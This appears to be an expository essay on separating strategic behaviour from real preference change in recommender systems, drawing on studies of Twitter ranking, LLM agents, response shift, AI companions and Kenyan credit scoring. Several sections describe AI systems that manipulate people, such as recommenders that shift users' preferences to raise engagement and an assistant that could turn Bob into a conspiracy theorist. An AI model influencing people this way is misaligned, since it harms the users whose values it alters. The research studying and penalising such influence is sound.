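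Private modes and fresh accounts are ready-made but flawed versions of the same test. The listener decides when to use a private mode. If she opens a private session only when she is in the mood for pop, she will finish most of the pop she plays there even if she has never thought about the recommender. The service could avoid this problem by making some sessions private at random and telling her so at the start. With a fresh account, the recommender has no data on her yet, so she may think that each early choice counts for more and try harder to steer it than before.

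All these tests, like an announcement that learning has stopped, work only if the listener believes that nothing will learn from her. A download to a device with no account is easier to trust than a notice on the screen. A question is especially weak when the service asks it, because the service is also the system that learns from her. If she wants less pop in her feed, it helps her to say "I'd skip it anyway" whether or not it's true, and an analyst who believed her would conclude that strategy played no part in her skipping.

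### What Twitter users said they wanted

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. Social media platforms mostly rank posts by revealed preferences, treating a reply or a long look as a sign that the user wants more of the same. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

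On average, people rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, although Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The political tweets it selected were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

Milli and her coauthors built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, using the ten that the person said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets might do better.

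People may tell researchers that they dislike angry tweets because it sounds better, so researchers can't assume that the answers reflect people's values and the clicks reflect their weaknesses. A binding choice made in advance would be stronger evidence than an answer alone. If people who say they don't want angry tweets also choose to keep them out of tomorrow's feed, they are more likely to mean what they say.

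The audit took place at one point in time, so the gap between what users said they wanted and what they clicked on doesn't show that anyone had changed. Milli and colleagues also note that earlier recommendations can shape the chronological feed, as they did in the later experiment on X. A repeated survey would detect change better. If a user spent more time on angry tweets each month while still saying that she didn't want them, her considered preferences would look stable and her behavior would need another explanation.

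### Telling an agent or showing it

People can also state their preferences as instructions to an AI agent. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's choices and another copy her instructions. Each copy then predicted her choices in 13 new pairs.

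The agent that had seen a participant's choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that had her written instructions was right 71% of the time. The first did better for 46% of participants and the second for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Both were only modestly better than an agent that knew nothing about the person, which was right 65% of the time. On average, two well-chosen examples of a person's choices were as useful as her written instructions.

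Most of the gap seems to arise because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own.

Some preferences are especially hard to describe. Suppose someone takes a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but takes a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which shouldn't flip her preference under standard expected utility theory, but many people's preferences do flip. For each pattern of this kind that a participant showed, the instructed agent's accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower, while the accuracy of the agent that had seen the participant's choices was 2.6 points lower.

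An assistant should therefore be careful when a user rewrites her instructions. If she used to write "play it safe" and now writes "take the safe option unless the other pays much more on average", she may have become bolder, or she may have wanted this all along and only now put it into words.

The experiment favors learning from choices in one respect, because it scores both agents against the person's later choices. An agent gets credit for copying her mistakes and loses points for following her considered view whenever she acts against it. That matters little for lotteries, where few people feel tempted or ashamed, but it could matter a lot for angry tweets.

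Participants weren't good at telling which agent was more accurate for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% let that agent decide for them, which isn't significantly better than chance. Ellis and Huang also gave some agents both a participant's instructions and her choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. A person whose words and choices disagree may therefore get a different decision depending on which company's model she uses.

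### When the answer changes and the values don't

Survey answers can change for reasons unrelated to values. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that more people favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the wording the same, but they have less control over how respondents interpret it.

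Health researchers have studied this problem for decades under the name "response shift". According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term comes from a 1979 paper by Howard and colleagues on a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, but said in interviews that the program had helped. Howard and colleagues suggested that the program had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic.

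The usual definition comes from Sprangers and Schwartz in 1999. As Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) report in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, it covers changes in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation that come from any of these sources:

| Change | What happens | How it might affect a rating of pop |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The person's internal standards change | After hearing superb jazz, she saves 9 and 10 for music that good |
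| Reprioritization | Parts of the thing rated become more or less important | She now cares more about musicianship than about a catchy chorus |
| Reconceptualization | The person redefines the thing itself | She no longer counts her favorite singer as pop |

Recalibration and reconceptualization can lower her rating of pop even if she enjoys every song as much as before. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes reprioritization, by contrast, as a change in a person's values. A researcher who corrected for all response shift before comparing her ratings would therefore remove some of the change in values that this kind of study is meant to detect.

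Researchers can look for new priorities by asking people about them directly. In one interview method that Sébille and colleagues review, patients name the five areas most important to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. If a patient moves 20 points from work to family, her priorities may have changed. But because the total is fixed, a patient who falls ill and gives 20 points to her health must take them from other areas, even if she cares about her work and family as much as before.

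### Re-rating the past

Howard and colleagues also proposed the then-test, a way to detect changed standards. After a treatment, patients rate their current condition and then re-rate their condition before the treatment. They presumably use their current standard for both ratings, so the difference should show the real change.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiation therapy and 5 afterward. His clinician is puzzled because Bill still complains of discomfort. Looking back, Bill says he should have rated the earlier pain as 6. His ratings fell by three points, but by his present standard the pain fell by only one. The other two points are the difference between his original 8 and the 6 he would give now.

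Suppose the listener's rating of how much she likes pop also fell from 8 to 5. If she now rates her earlier liking a 5, her standard has changed but her liking hasn't. If she still rates it an 8, her standard is unchanged and she likes pop less than she did. The test doesn't show whether she likes it less because her values changed or because she has a lower opinion of current songs.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on memory. People often reconstruct the past from the present and their assumptions about how much they have changed. A listener who thinks of her taste as fixed may give her earlier liking a 5 because that is what she feels now. The researcher will then attribute the whole drop to changed standards and miss a real change in what she likes. Patients who have been through a hard treatment may make the opposite error and remember their earlier state as worse than it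 was, because they want the effort to have been worthwhile. Another problem in Bill's case was that he was looking at both of his old scores when he revised one of them.

Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 quantitative studies of response shift and found that 87% had detected some. In studies using the then-test, the median shift was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, and included any errors in patients' memories. An error of that size could still hide, or be mistaken for, many of the effects researchers look for in people's attitudes.

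A diary would help. If the listener had written down in March why she gave pop an 8 and which songs she had in mind, she could rate the same songs again in June without having to remember how she felt.

### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Since 1956, psychologists have run experiments in which people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they turned down, so they adjust their attitudes to fit the choice. If that is right, a recommender could make someone fonder of jazz just by getting her to pick it once.

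Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern appears when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's liking for song A is 6 and for song B is 4, but her mood randomly adds or subtracts one point each time she rates a song. An experimenter who wants songs with equal ratings will use this pair only if both get a 5. She then chooses A because she likes it more. When she rates the songs again, A gets 6 on average and B gets 4, so the chosen song has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, although her liking for both has stayed the same.

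This happens even if she doesn't choose perfectly. If she picks A only three times in four, the chosen song still ends up one point ahead on average. It comes out ahead because the experimenter sorts the songs by her choice, and her choice contains information about her liking that the first rating didn't capture.

The mistake is easier to see with repeated choices. In an experiment that Chen and Risen discuss, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. They took the rejected one 37% of the time. If choosing had no effect on their preferences, we should expect about 33%, not the 50% that the experimenters expected. Suppose a child picks sticker A over B, and the third sticker is C. Her true order is then probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and she prefers B to C only in the first.

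Chen and Risen also offered a general proof, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* showed that it was incorrect as stated. The problem with the experiments remains, as the example with two songs shows, and Chen and Risen found it in real data. They had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints that they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, in which their chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart. The other half chose after the second ranking, in which their prints had already moved 1.75 places apart. The difference between the groups wasn't significant.

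In a second experiment with 100 people, participants made fewer choices and expected to take home the print they picked. The figures were 1.94 places for those who chose after the first ranking but before the second, and 0.94 for those who chose after both (*P* = 0.06), so choosing itself may have had some effect.

*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* tested choices that couldn't reflect any existing preference. People believed that they were choosing between vacation destinations flashed on a screen too fast to read, but what flashed up was nonsense. Their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked still rose, though not when a computer picked for them. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four results from corrected designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier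 meta-analysis of conventional experiments. A later meta-analysis of corrected experiments, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, states its conclusion in its title, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. Choosing does seem to change how much people like the options, but by much less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

A streaming service could easily repeat the mistake of concluding that people's tastes have changed when they haven't. Suppose that in June it surveys listeners who rated pop and jazz equally in January and have since started choosing jazz. Their ratings of jazz will have risen relative to pop, even if the January ratings were just noisy and these people liked jazz better all along. Following Chen and Risen, the service should compare them with listeners who gave the same ratings in January but started choosing jazz only after the June survey.

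### Liking an AI companion and wanting it

So far, "liking" has stood for everything a person might report about an option. Psychologists distinguish liking from "wanting", the urge to seek something out or keep it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both in a randomized trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

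The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions. These ranged from a cold, formal version to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a relationship.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, people who used the relationship-seeking versions rated them 11 points more engaging than other people rated the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen.

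The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may be partly a response to the coming loss rather than a steady growth in attachment. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also reported about a 6-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

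Because people may not report such feelings accurately, Kirk and colleagues also gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, and 44% did. Their average sadness rating was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without a goodbye, so what participants reported broadly matched what they did. The choice is an imperfect measure of attachment, though, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

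Over the month, 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. As with the song ratings, noise alone would put some people in this category. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable, since noise should affect them about equally. That comparison implies one more person showing this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

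An assistant that learned only from how often people came back would miss that they liked it less over time, while one that learned only from ratings after a first conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm companion a month later. Neither measure obviously reflects the person's values. Talking with the warmer versions for a month did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health, which makes it harder to argue that they wanted the AI more because it was good for them.

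The trial also found changes in belief. People given relationship-seeking versions saw their AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14 points, and became somewhat more inclined to think AI systems are conscious. Someone who thinks she is leaving a friend has more reason to be sad than someone who thinks she is closing a program, even if both care about friendship equally. Random assignment shows that the AI's manner caused the change in wanting. To find out whether people's values had changed, researchers would have to test whether the wanting persisted after people returned to their earlier view of the AI.

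### When words and choices agree

Suppose the listener has started skipping pop on the streaming service. Researchers ask her how much she likes pop, and they also give her a real choice that she believes no system will learn from.

| Her answer | Her unobserved choice | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Likes pop as much as before | Pop | She skips pop to steer the recommender |
| Likes pop as much as before | Something else | She expects poor songs, skips out of habit or doesn't want to seem fickle |
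| Likes pop less | Something else | Her values have changed, or she expects poor songs |
| Likes pop less | Pop | Her rating standards have changed, or her answer was strategic |

Even if a listener says she prefers other genres to pop and chooses them, researchers need to play her some good pop songs to find out whether her values have changed.

Agreement between what people say and what they do is much weaker evidence of changed values when the same motive can affect both. Suppose 200 listeners skip pop, 100 because they no longer like it and 100 to steer the service's recommendations. Everyone in the first group says they dislike pop. If the service asks, and 80 of the steerers say the same, then only 100 of the 180 people whose words match their skips (56%) have stopped liking pop. If outside researchers ask, and only 10 steerers claim to dislike it, the share is 100 out of 110 (91%).

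Participants in the Twitter audit had little reason to misstate their preferences, because they were answering researchers and not Twitter. A platform that surveys its own users can measure how much they distort their answers by telling a random half that the recommender will use their answers and the other half that it won't. If more people in the first half say they dislike pop, some of them are misstating their tastes to influence what the platform recommends.

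## Models of strategic response and of changing preferences

Experiments and surveys show how people respond to a streaming service's current recommender, but the service also wants to know how they will respond to one it hasn't launched. Consider the listener who now finishes 38% of pop songs. A new recommender that reacts less to each skip might raise that share back toward 73% if she is skipping songs to steer the recommender, but not if she has stopped liking pop.

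In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized forecasters for using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new government policies. He argued that the equations captured people's responses to the old policies and could fail once a new policy gave people reasons to act differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, how strongly firms respond to a tax credit for investment depends on how long they expect it to last, so data on a temporary credit are a poor guide to the effects of a permanent one.

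The usual remedy is a structural model, which has separate terms for what people want, what they believe and what limits them. If a new policy changes only their beliefs or limits, an analyst can use the model with the new ones to predict what people will do. For the listener, such a model would have separate terms for *v*, *q* and *s*. But her behavior alone isn't enough to estimate all three, so the analyst has to assume that some part of the model is known or constant, and can then detect change only in the other parts.

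### Known goals: gaming a formula in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones, and some applicants try to game the score. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) modeled this kind of gaming and tested the model in a field experiment.

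Suppose a formula pays someone β for each text she sends in a week. Without the payment, she would send *x*(0) texts. Sending a different number, *x*, costs her ½*c*(*x* − *x*(0))² in effort and inconvenience, where *c* is larger for behavior that is harder to change. One more text is worth sending as long as β exceeds the extra cost, which is *c*(*x* − *x*(0)). She therefore stops at

*x* = *x*(0) + β/*c*.

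If the formula covers several kinds of behavior, β becomes a list of weights and *c* a matrix of costs, *C*, and the result is *x*(0) + *C*⁻¹β. Björkegren and his coauthors measured payments in US cents and estimated *c* at about 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A payment of 1 cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week, compared with about two extra calls for 1 cent per call.

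To estimate these costs, the researchers had 1,557 people in Nairobi install an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid participants the same amount whatever they did, which revealed their natural behavior. In other weeks, it offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Because the payments were random, other changes in people's lives didn't distort the average response.

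The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. The standard formula for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, since high earners tended to call more and text less. By the researchers' equation, a typical person who knew the formula would send about 11 fewer texts. A second formula, designed to account for gaming, subtracted only 0.107 cents per text, which would lead that person to send about three fewer.

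Some participants saw the formula, and others learned only what the app was estimating. Across all the challenges of this kind, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, compared with 39% when they couldn't. Those who couldn't see the income formula seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, although these changes weren't statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a value learner that assumed they knew the formula would infer that they wanted to look poor, when they more likely wanted the money and guessed wrong about how to get it.

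Disclosing the standard formulas raised their typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The formulas that allowed for gaming had an error of $4.13 when disclosed, only 9.3% higher than the standard formulas had when hidden. (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, a 2020 version of the paper, put this figure at about 8%.) The difference between the two kinds of disclosed formula was significant when all the challenges were pooled (*P* = 0.02), but not for income alone.

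Gaming does this damage because some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the designer could adjust the formula to allow for it. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th. When two people send equally few texts, you can't tell from the counts alone whether both are high earners or one is just good at gaming.

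### How far the Kenyan model can be trusted

The experiment also tested whether the model still worked when the rules changed, which is the purpose of a structural model. The researchers had estimated costs from payments for single behaviors and used them to predict responses to formulas that combined several. For the formulas that accounted for gaming, the model predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard formulas, it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The model ranked the two types of formula correctly but overestimated the difference between them.

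In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) check the assumption about costs. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the equation implies, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards. They also consider an operator whose formula is already in use and who has no record of people's natural behavior. Most large recommenders are in this position, because people have been responding to them for years. The operator can still estimate natural behavior and costs by randomly varying the weight on each behavior, but the results then depend more on the model being right.

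Asking people to predict how others would respond is cheaper than running an experiment. The researchers had 171 people, including academics and research staff, predict how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The costs of changing behavior implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, formulas based on the predictions still did much better than the standard formula at estimating income and about as well at estimating intelligence.

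Many companies keep their formulas secret and regularly retrain them on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three kinds of behavior, one of which was both informative and easy to game. The first formula gave that behavior a weight of 3.01. After people responded by gaming it, retraining cut the weight to −0.02. People then stopped gaming it, and the next retraining returned the weight to 3.01. Each formula fitted the data it was trained on but failed in use. An analyst who ignored gaming might think people kept changing, although their natural behavior and their goal stayed the same.

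The model can't detect a change in values because it assumes that everyone wants a higher payment and that each person's natural behavior is constant. Suppose a woman who earns 1 cent per text sends 29 more texts than usual. Under the model, all 29 are due to the payment, but she may have fallen in love. Assigning payments at random solves this problem for the average of many people, but not for an individual like her.

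The assumption that people share a goal is also less plausible for a recommender than for a lender. Nearly every borrower wants a better score, but one listener may skip pop to hear less of it while another skips jazz to hear more pop. To estimate strategy in this way, a streaming service would first have to find out how each listener was trying to change their recommendations.

### Constant values: choosing what to reveal

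Other models allow people to want different things but assume that what each person wants stays the same. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen and colleagues describe a game in which the platform moves first by announcing how it will turn behavior into recommendations. It has a list of possible user types and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which type it faces. The user knows all this and chooses how to respond to each kind of item. A strategic user cares about where the recommendations will settle in the long run, so the platform can't remove her reason to steer them just by waiting longer to use her data.

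Suppose a service sorts listeners into pop fans, who finish 80% of pop songs and get only pop, and jazz fans, who finish 20% of them and get only jazz. Each pop song a listener finishes multiplies the odds that she is a pop fan by four, and each one she skips divides them by four, so in the long run the service classifies her by whether she finishes more pop songs than she skips. One listener enjoys both genres and, when she behaves naturally, finishes 73% of the songs in each. She would rather get only pop than only jazz, so she behaves naturally and gets only pop.

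The service then adds a third type, the mixed listener, who finishes half of all pop songs and gets equal amounts of pop and jazz. She would love that feed. But if she keeps finishing 73% of pop songs, the service will still classify her as a pop fan. Below about 66%, it is more likely to classify her as a mixed listener, so she skips a few songs she likes and finishes 65%.

She now has the feed she wanted, but the service does worse. She finishes 65% of the pop and 73% of the jazz, for an average of 69%, down from 73%. Cen and colleagues show more generally that giving a platform a richer set of user types normally helps it but can hurt it when users are strategic. The log would also show her finishing fewer pop songs than before, although she likes pop just as much.

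Strategic behavior can also help a platform. If the algorithm stays the same and the platform and the user want similar things, a strategic user may give clearer signals than a naive one. Problems arise when the platform uses the same data for another purpose, such as training a different algorithm or deciding how much pop music to license.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a recommender that first records what people choose and then uses those choices to make recommendations. In the model, people who know this exaggerate whatever sets them apart from others. Someone with unusual tastes may avoid popular songs she enjoys because she fears the recommender will classify her as a typical listener and stop offering the unusual ones. The paper's large online survey found that people do choose content partly to influence later recommendations.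 One proposed remedy is to tell users that the recommender will ignore their choices of universally popular items.

Under their model, if the listener's log shows that she skips the biggest pop hits but still plays obscure pop, she may be trying to signal that she isn't a typical pop fan. If she has lost interest in pop generally, she should skip both. This evidence would only be suggestive, because she might have grown tired of hits.

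Shirali's 2025 model, which includes the person with a distracting favorite singer, divides each user into a deliberate part, which decides whether to engage with something, and an impulsive part, which decides for how long. Time spent on impulse misleads the algorithm, so the deliberate part has to correct it by refusing some things altogether. This works only if the user plans far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm ends up serving its own objective instead of hers. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead she has to plan. A user who starts planning further ahead, or who notices a new button, could therefore change her behavior substantially without changing what she values.

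All three models hold values constant, so they would be wrong about a listener who really had stopped liking pop. They were also built mainly to work out what strategic people would do, not to estimate how strategic a particular person is. Cen and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to remove the effects of strategy from recorded behavior, because people have so many reasons to strategize.

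They recommend reducing those reasons instead. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to strategize and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ. A platform could move toward this by offering a choice of algorithms or other ways to give feedback. These changes would also make behavior easier to interpret. If the listener could limit pop with a slider and still skipped it, her skips would be less likely to be attempts to steer the recommender.

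### A known choice rule: preferences that move

Recommenders can also change what people like, and a company might want to predict such changes before it launches a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They assume they know how people choose given their current preferences, but not how those preferences change.

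The method represents each item by a list of numbers, *x*, and a person's current preferences by another, *u*. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results gives the item's value to her. As in the usual observation model, the chance that she picks an item from those on offer is proportional to the exponential of this value. Her preferences are hidden, as are the beliefs and moods that help determine how they will change.

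A neural network takes the items a person has seen so far and the ones she chose, and estimates her current preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will choose next. The researchers adjust the network until the predictions match people's actual choices. The training data never include anyone's true preferences, so the network learns to estimate preferences that would explain the choices if the choice rule were correct.

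To predict the effects of a new recommender, the researchers simulate a person using it. The recommender offers some items, the network estimates what the person would choose, and the researchers add a simulated choice to her history. They repeat this for many steps and many possible futures, then average the results. A variant first uses a person's later choices to infer her initial preferences, then simulates what would have happened if she had used a different recommender from the start. This is useful because her preferences may have shifted long before anyone studies them.

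Some change is normal, so the researchers needed a baseline. Ideally, it would show how someone's preferences would develop if she could see everything on offer and had full control over her own development. They approximated this with a recommender that shows items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". The random recommender is in effect a simulated control group, but it isn't neutral. If most of a service's catalog is pop, random recommendations will be mostly pop too, and a listener may grow to like pop for that reason.

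### What the simulations found

Because no one can observe real people's true preferences, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions. The users also tended to adopt preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy.

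The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one that planned ahead. They also trained a recommender that planned ahead but lost points for serving items people would not have valued under their initial or natural preferences. The table shows total engagement with the chosen items, measured under three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
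|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed naturally | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by pushing nearly everyone toward the same preferences. The items its users ended up with had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced engagement by 30%.

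The researchers got these results using the simulated users' true dynamics. When they trained the recommenders on the neural network's estimates instead, the penalty still worked. But the network overestimated the total score of the recommender without a penalty, which was 7.17 across the three measures by its estimates and 3.36 in truth. A company relying on such estimates could choose correctly between two recommenders and still underestimate the harm one of them would do.

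These results don't show that real recommenders shift preferences this much. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulations so that the far-sighted recommender could gain from manipulation, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways. They also acknowledge that different preferences could produce identical choices. Assuming a particular mathematical form for the preferences was enough to recover them fairly well in the simulations, but it might not be enough for real people.

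### How the method would read a strategic listener

Suppose the service applies this method to the listener who is skipping pop only to steer the recommender. Her log-odds of finishing a pop song have fallen from 1 to −0.5. If the choice rule treats log-odds as a measure of preference, the method will record a 1.5-point loss of interest in pop, although only *s* has changed. The result would be the same for a listener who wrongly expects filler.

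The simulated control group could then mislead the service. A random recommender doesn't learn from anyone, so if the listener knew she was using one, she would go back to finishing 73% of pop songs. But the network starts from its estimate of her current preferences and may predict that she will keep finishing about 38% of them, at least for a while.

The network could avoid this error if its training data included periods when listeners knew that nothing was learning from them. The data would then show people returning to pop as soon as learning stopped, and the network could predict this correctly for her. But it would still describe one stable taste as two sudden changes of preference.

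Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when the choice rule is wrong. Their estimates held up fairly well, and more accurate rules predicted choices better, so they suggest using predictive accuracy to refine the rule. This check works for some errors, but not for the one in the listener's case. A rule that counts her strategic skips as dislike predicts them just as well as the correct explanation does, as long as the recommender stays the same.

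An operator who used these estimates only to penalize recommenders might still do some good. The penalty would discourage recommenders from making people skip songs they like, which is a problem even if people's tastes haven't changed. The estimates would do more harm if the operator also used them to choose the listener's songs, because she would then hear less pop than she wants.

### Whose preferences should count

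Even if a system could perfectly predict how someone's preferences will change, it would still need a way to decide which of those preferences to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues study this problem by letting a person's reward function depend on her "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the world and θ. By their definition, a system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

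In their example, Bob's AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this and score it −100. Once exposure has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure 100. A system that adds up the score he gives at each step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, compared with 0 if it leaves him alone, so it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

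Judging everything by a person's initial preferences would protect Bob, but it could trap Charlie in reward lock-in with his therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues illustrate another problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, and he will then hate being a poet. The system has changed his preferences by trying to satisfy the old ones, and it will keep encouraging him to write however miserable he becomes.

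Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterward |
| Those she has at the start | Later changes of mind don't count |
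| Those she would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping her develop better ones |
| Those she has at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, with no thought for the future | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
| Those someone has judged to be the right ones | Someone has to make that judgment |
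| All those she could come to have, with none worse served than if the system did nothing | They may conflict so much that doing nothing is the only option |

The last answer is the most cautious. It would allow a tutor to change a student who would approve of the change both before and after it, but it would not allow Bob's system to do anything, because his two sets of preferences disagree completely.

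We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a change that most people would welcome. Suppose someone dreads exercise at first but loves it after her assistant has coaxed her into the habit. She too would score the first step at −100 and the later ones at 100.

Knowing why someone's behavior changed would help in some of these cases. If Bob changed only because the system told him falsehoods, his values may be unchanged, and we could ask what he would want if he knew the truth. If the listener is skipping pop to steer the recommender, she has only one set of preferences, so there is no conflict between an earlier and a later self to resolve. Because θ combines values with beliefs, anyone applying the framework would have to add these distinctions themselves.

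### Estimating strategy and values together

The Kenyan model estimates strategy while holding goals constant, and the 2022 method estimates changing preferences while holding the choice rule constant. To let *v* and *s* change together for the listener, the service would need evidence from outside her log every month, not just once.

Suppose the service turns learning off for one randomly chosen week each month, and she believes this. To keep *q* at 1, the service lets her hear part of each song before she decides whether to play all of it. Her log-odds are then *v* when learning is off and *v* + *s* when it is on. The results below are invented.

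| Month | Finished with learning on | Finished with learning off | Implied *v* | Implied *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 71% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 45% | 67% | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 38% | 60% | 0.4 | −0.9 |

In the first month, most of the drop from 73% was strategic. Between the third and sixth months, her strategy stayed the same, but she came to like pop somewhat less.

A service that didn't want to switch learning off could borrow a technique from the Kenyan experiment and vary how strongly it learns. Suppose it tells her, truthfully, that her skips will count only half as much as usual this week. In the sixth month, if her strategic response weakens in proportion, her log-odds should rise from −0.5 to −0.05, and she should finish 49% of pop songs. Extrapolating to skips that don't count at all gives log-odds of 0.4, or 60%. This assumes that her response is proportional, which was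 roughly true of phone use in Kenya, but the service would have to check it for music by trying several strengths.

The model still has to assume that her values stay constant within each month, but a week of hearing plenty of pop might revive her taste for it. The model would also register a habit of skipping as a change in *v*. Longer breaks would help reveal habits but would also give her values more time to change.

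The data would be noisy too. If the listener hears 200 pop songs in each of two weeks, the margin of error for the difference between the weeks is about 10 percentage points, so the service couldn't be sure that the fall from 67% to 60% with learning off was real. Combining data from many listeners would reduce the noise, but opposite strategies could cancel out in the average *s*. The service would therefore also have to estimate how much *s* varies between people, which requires observing the same listeners repeatedly with learning on and off.
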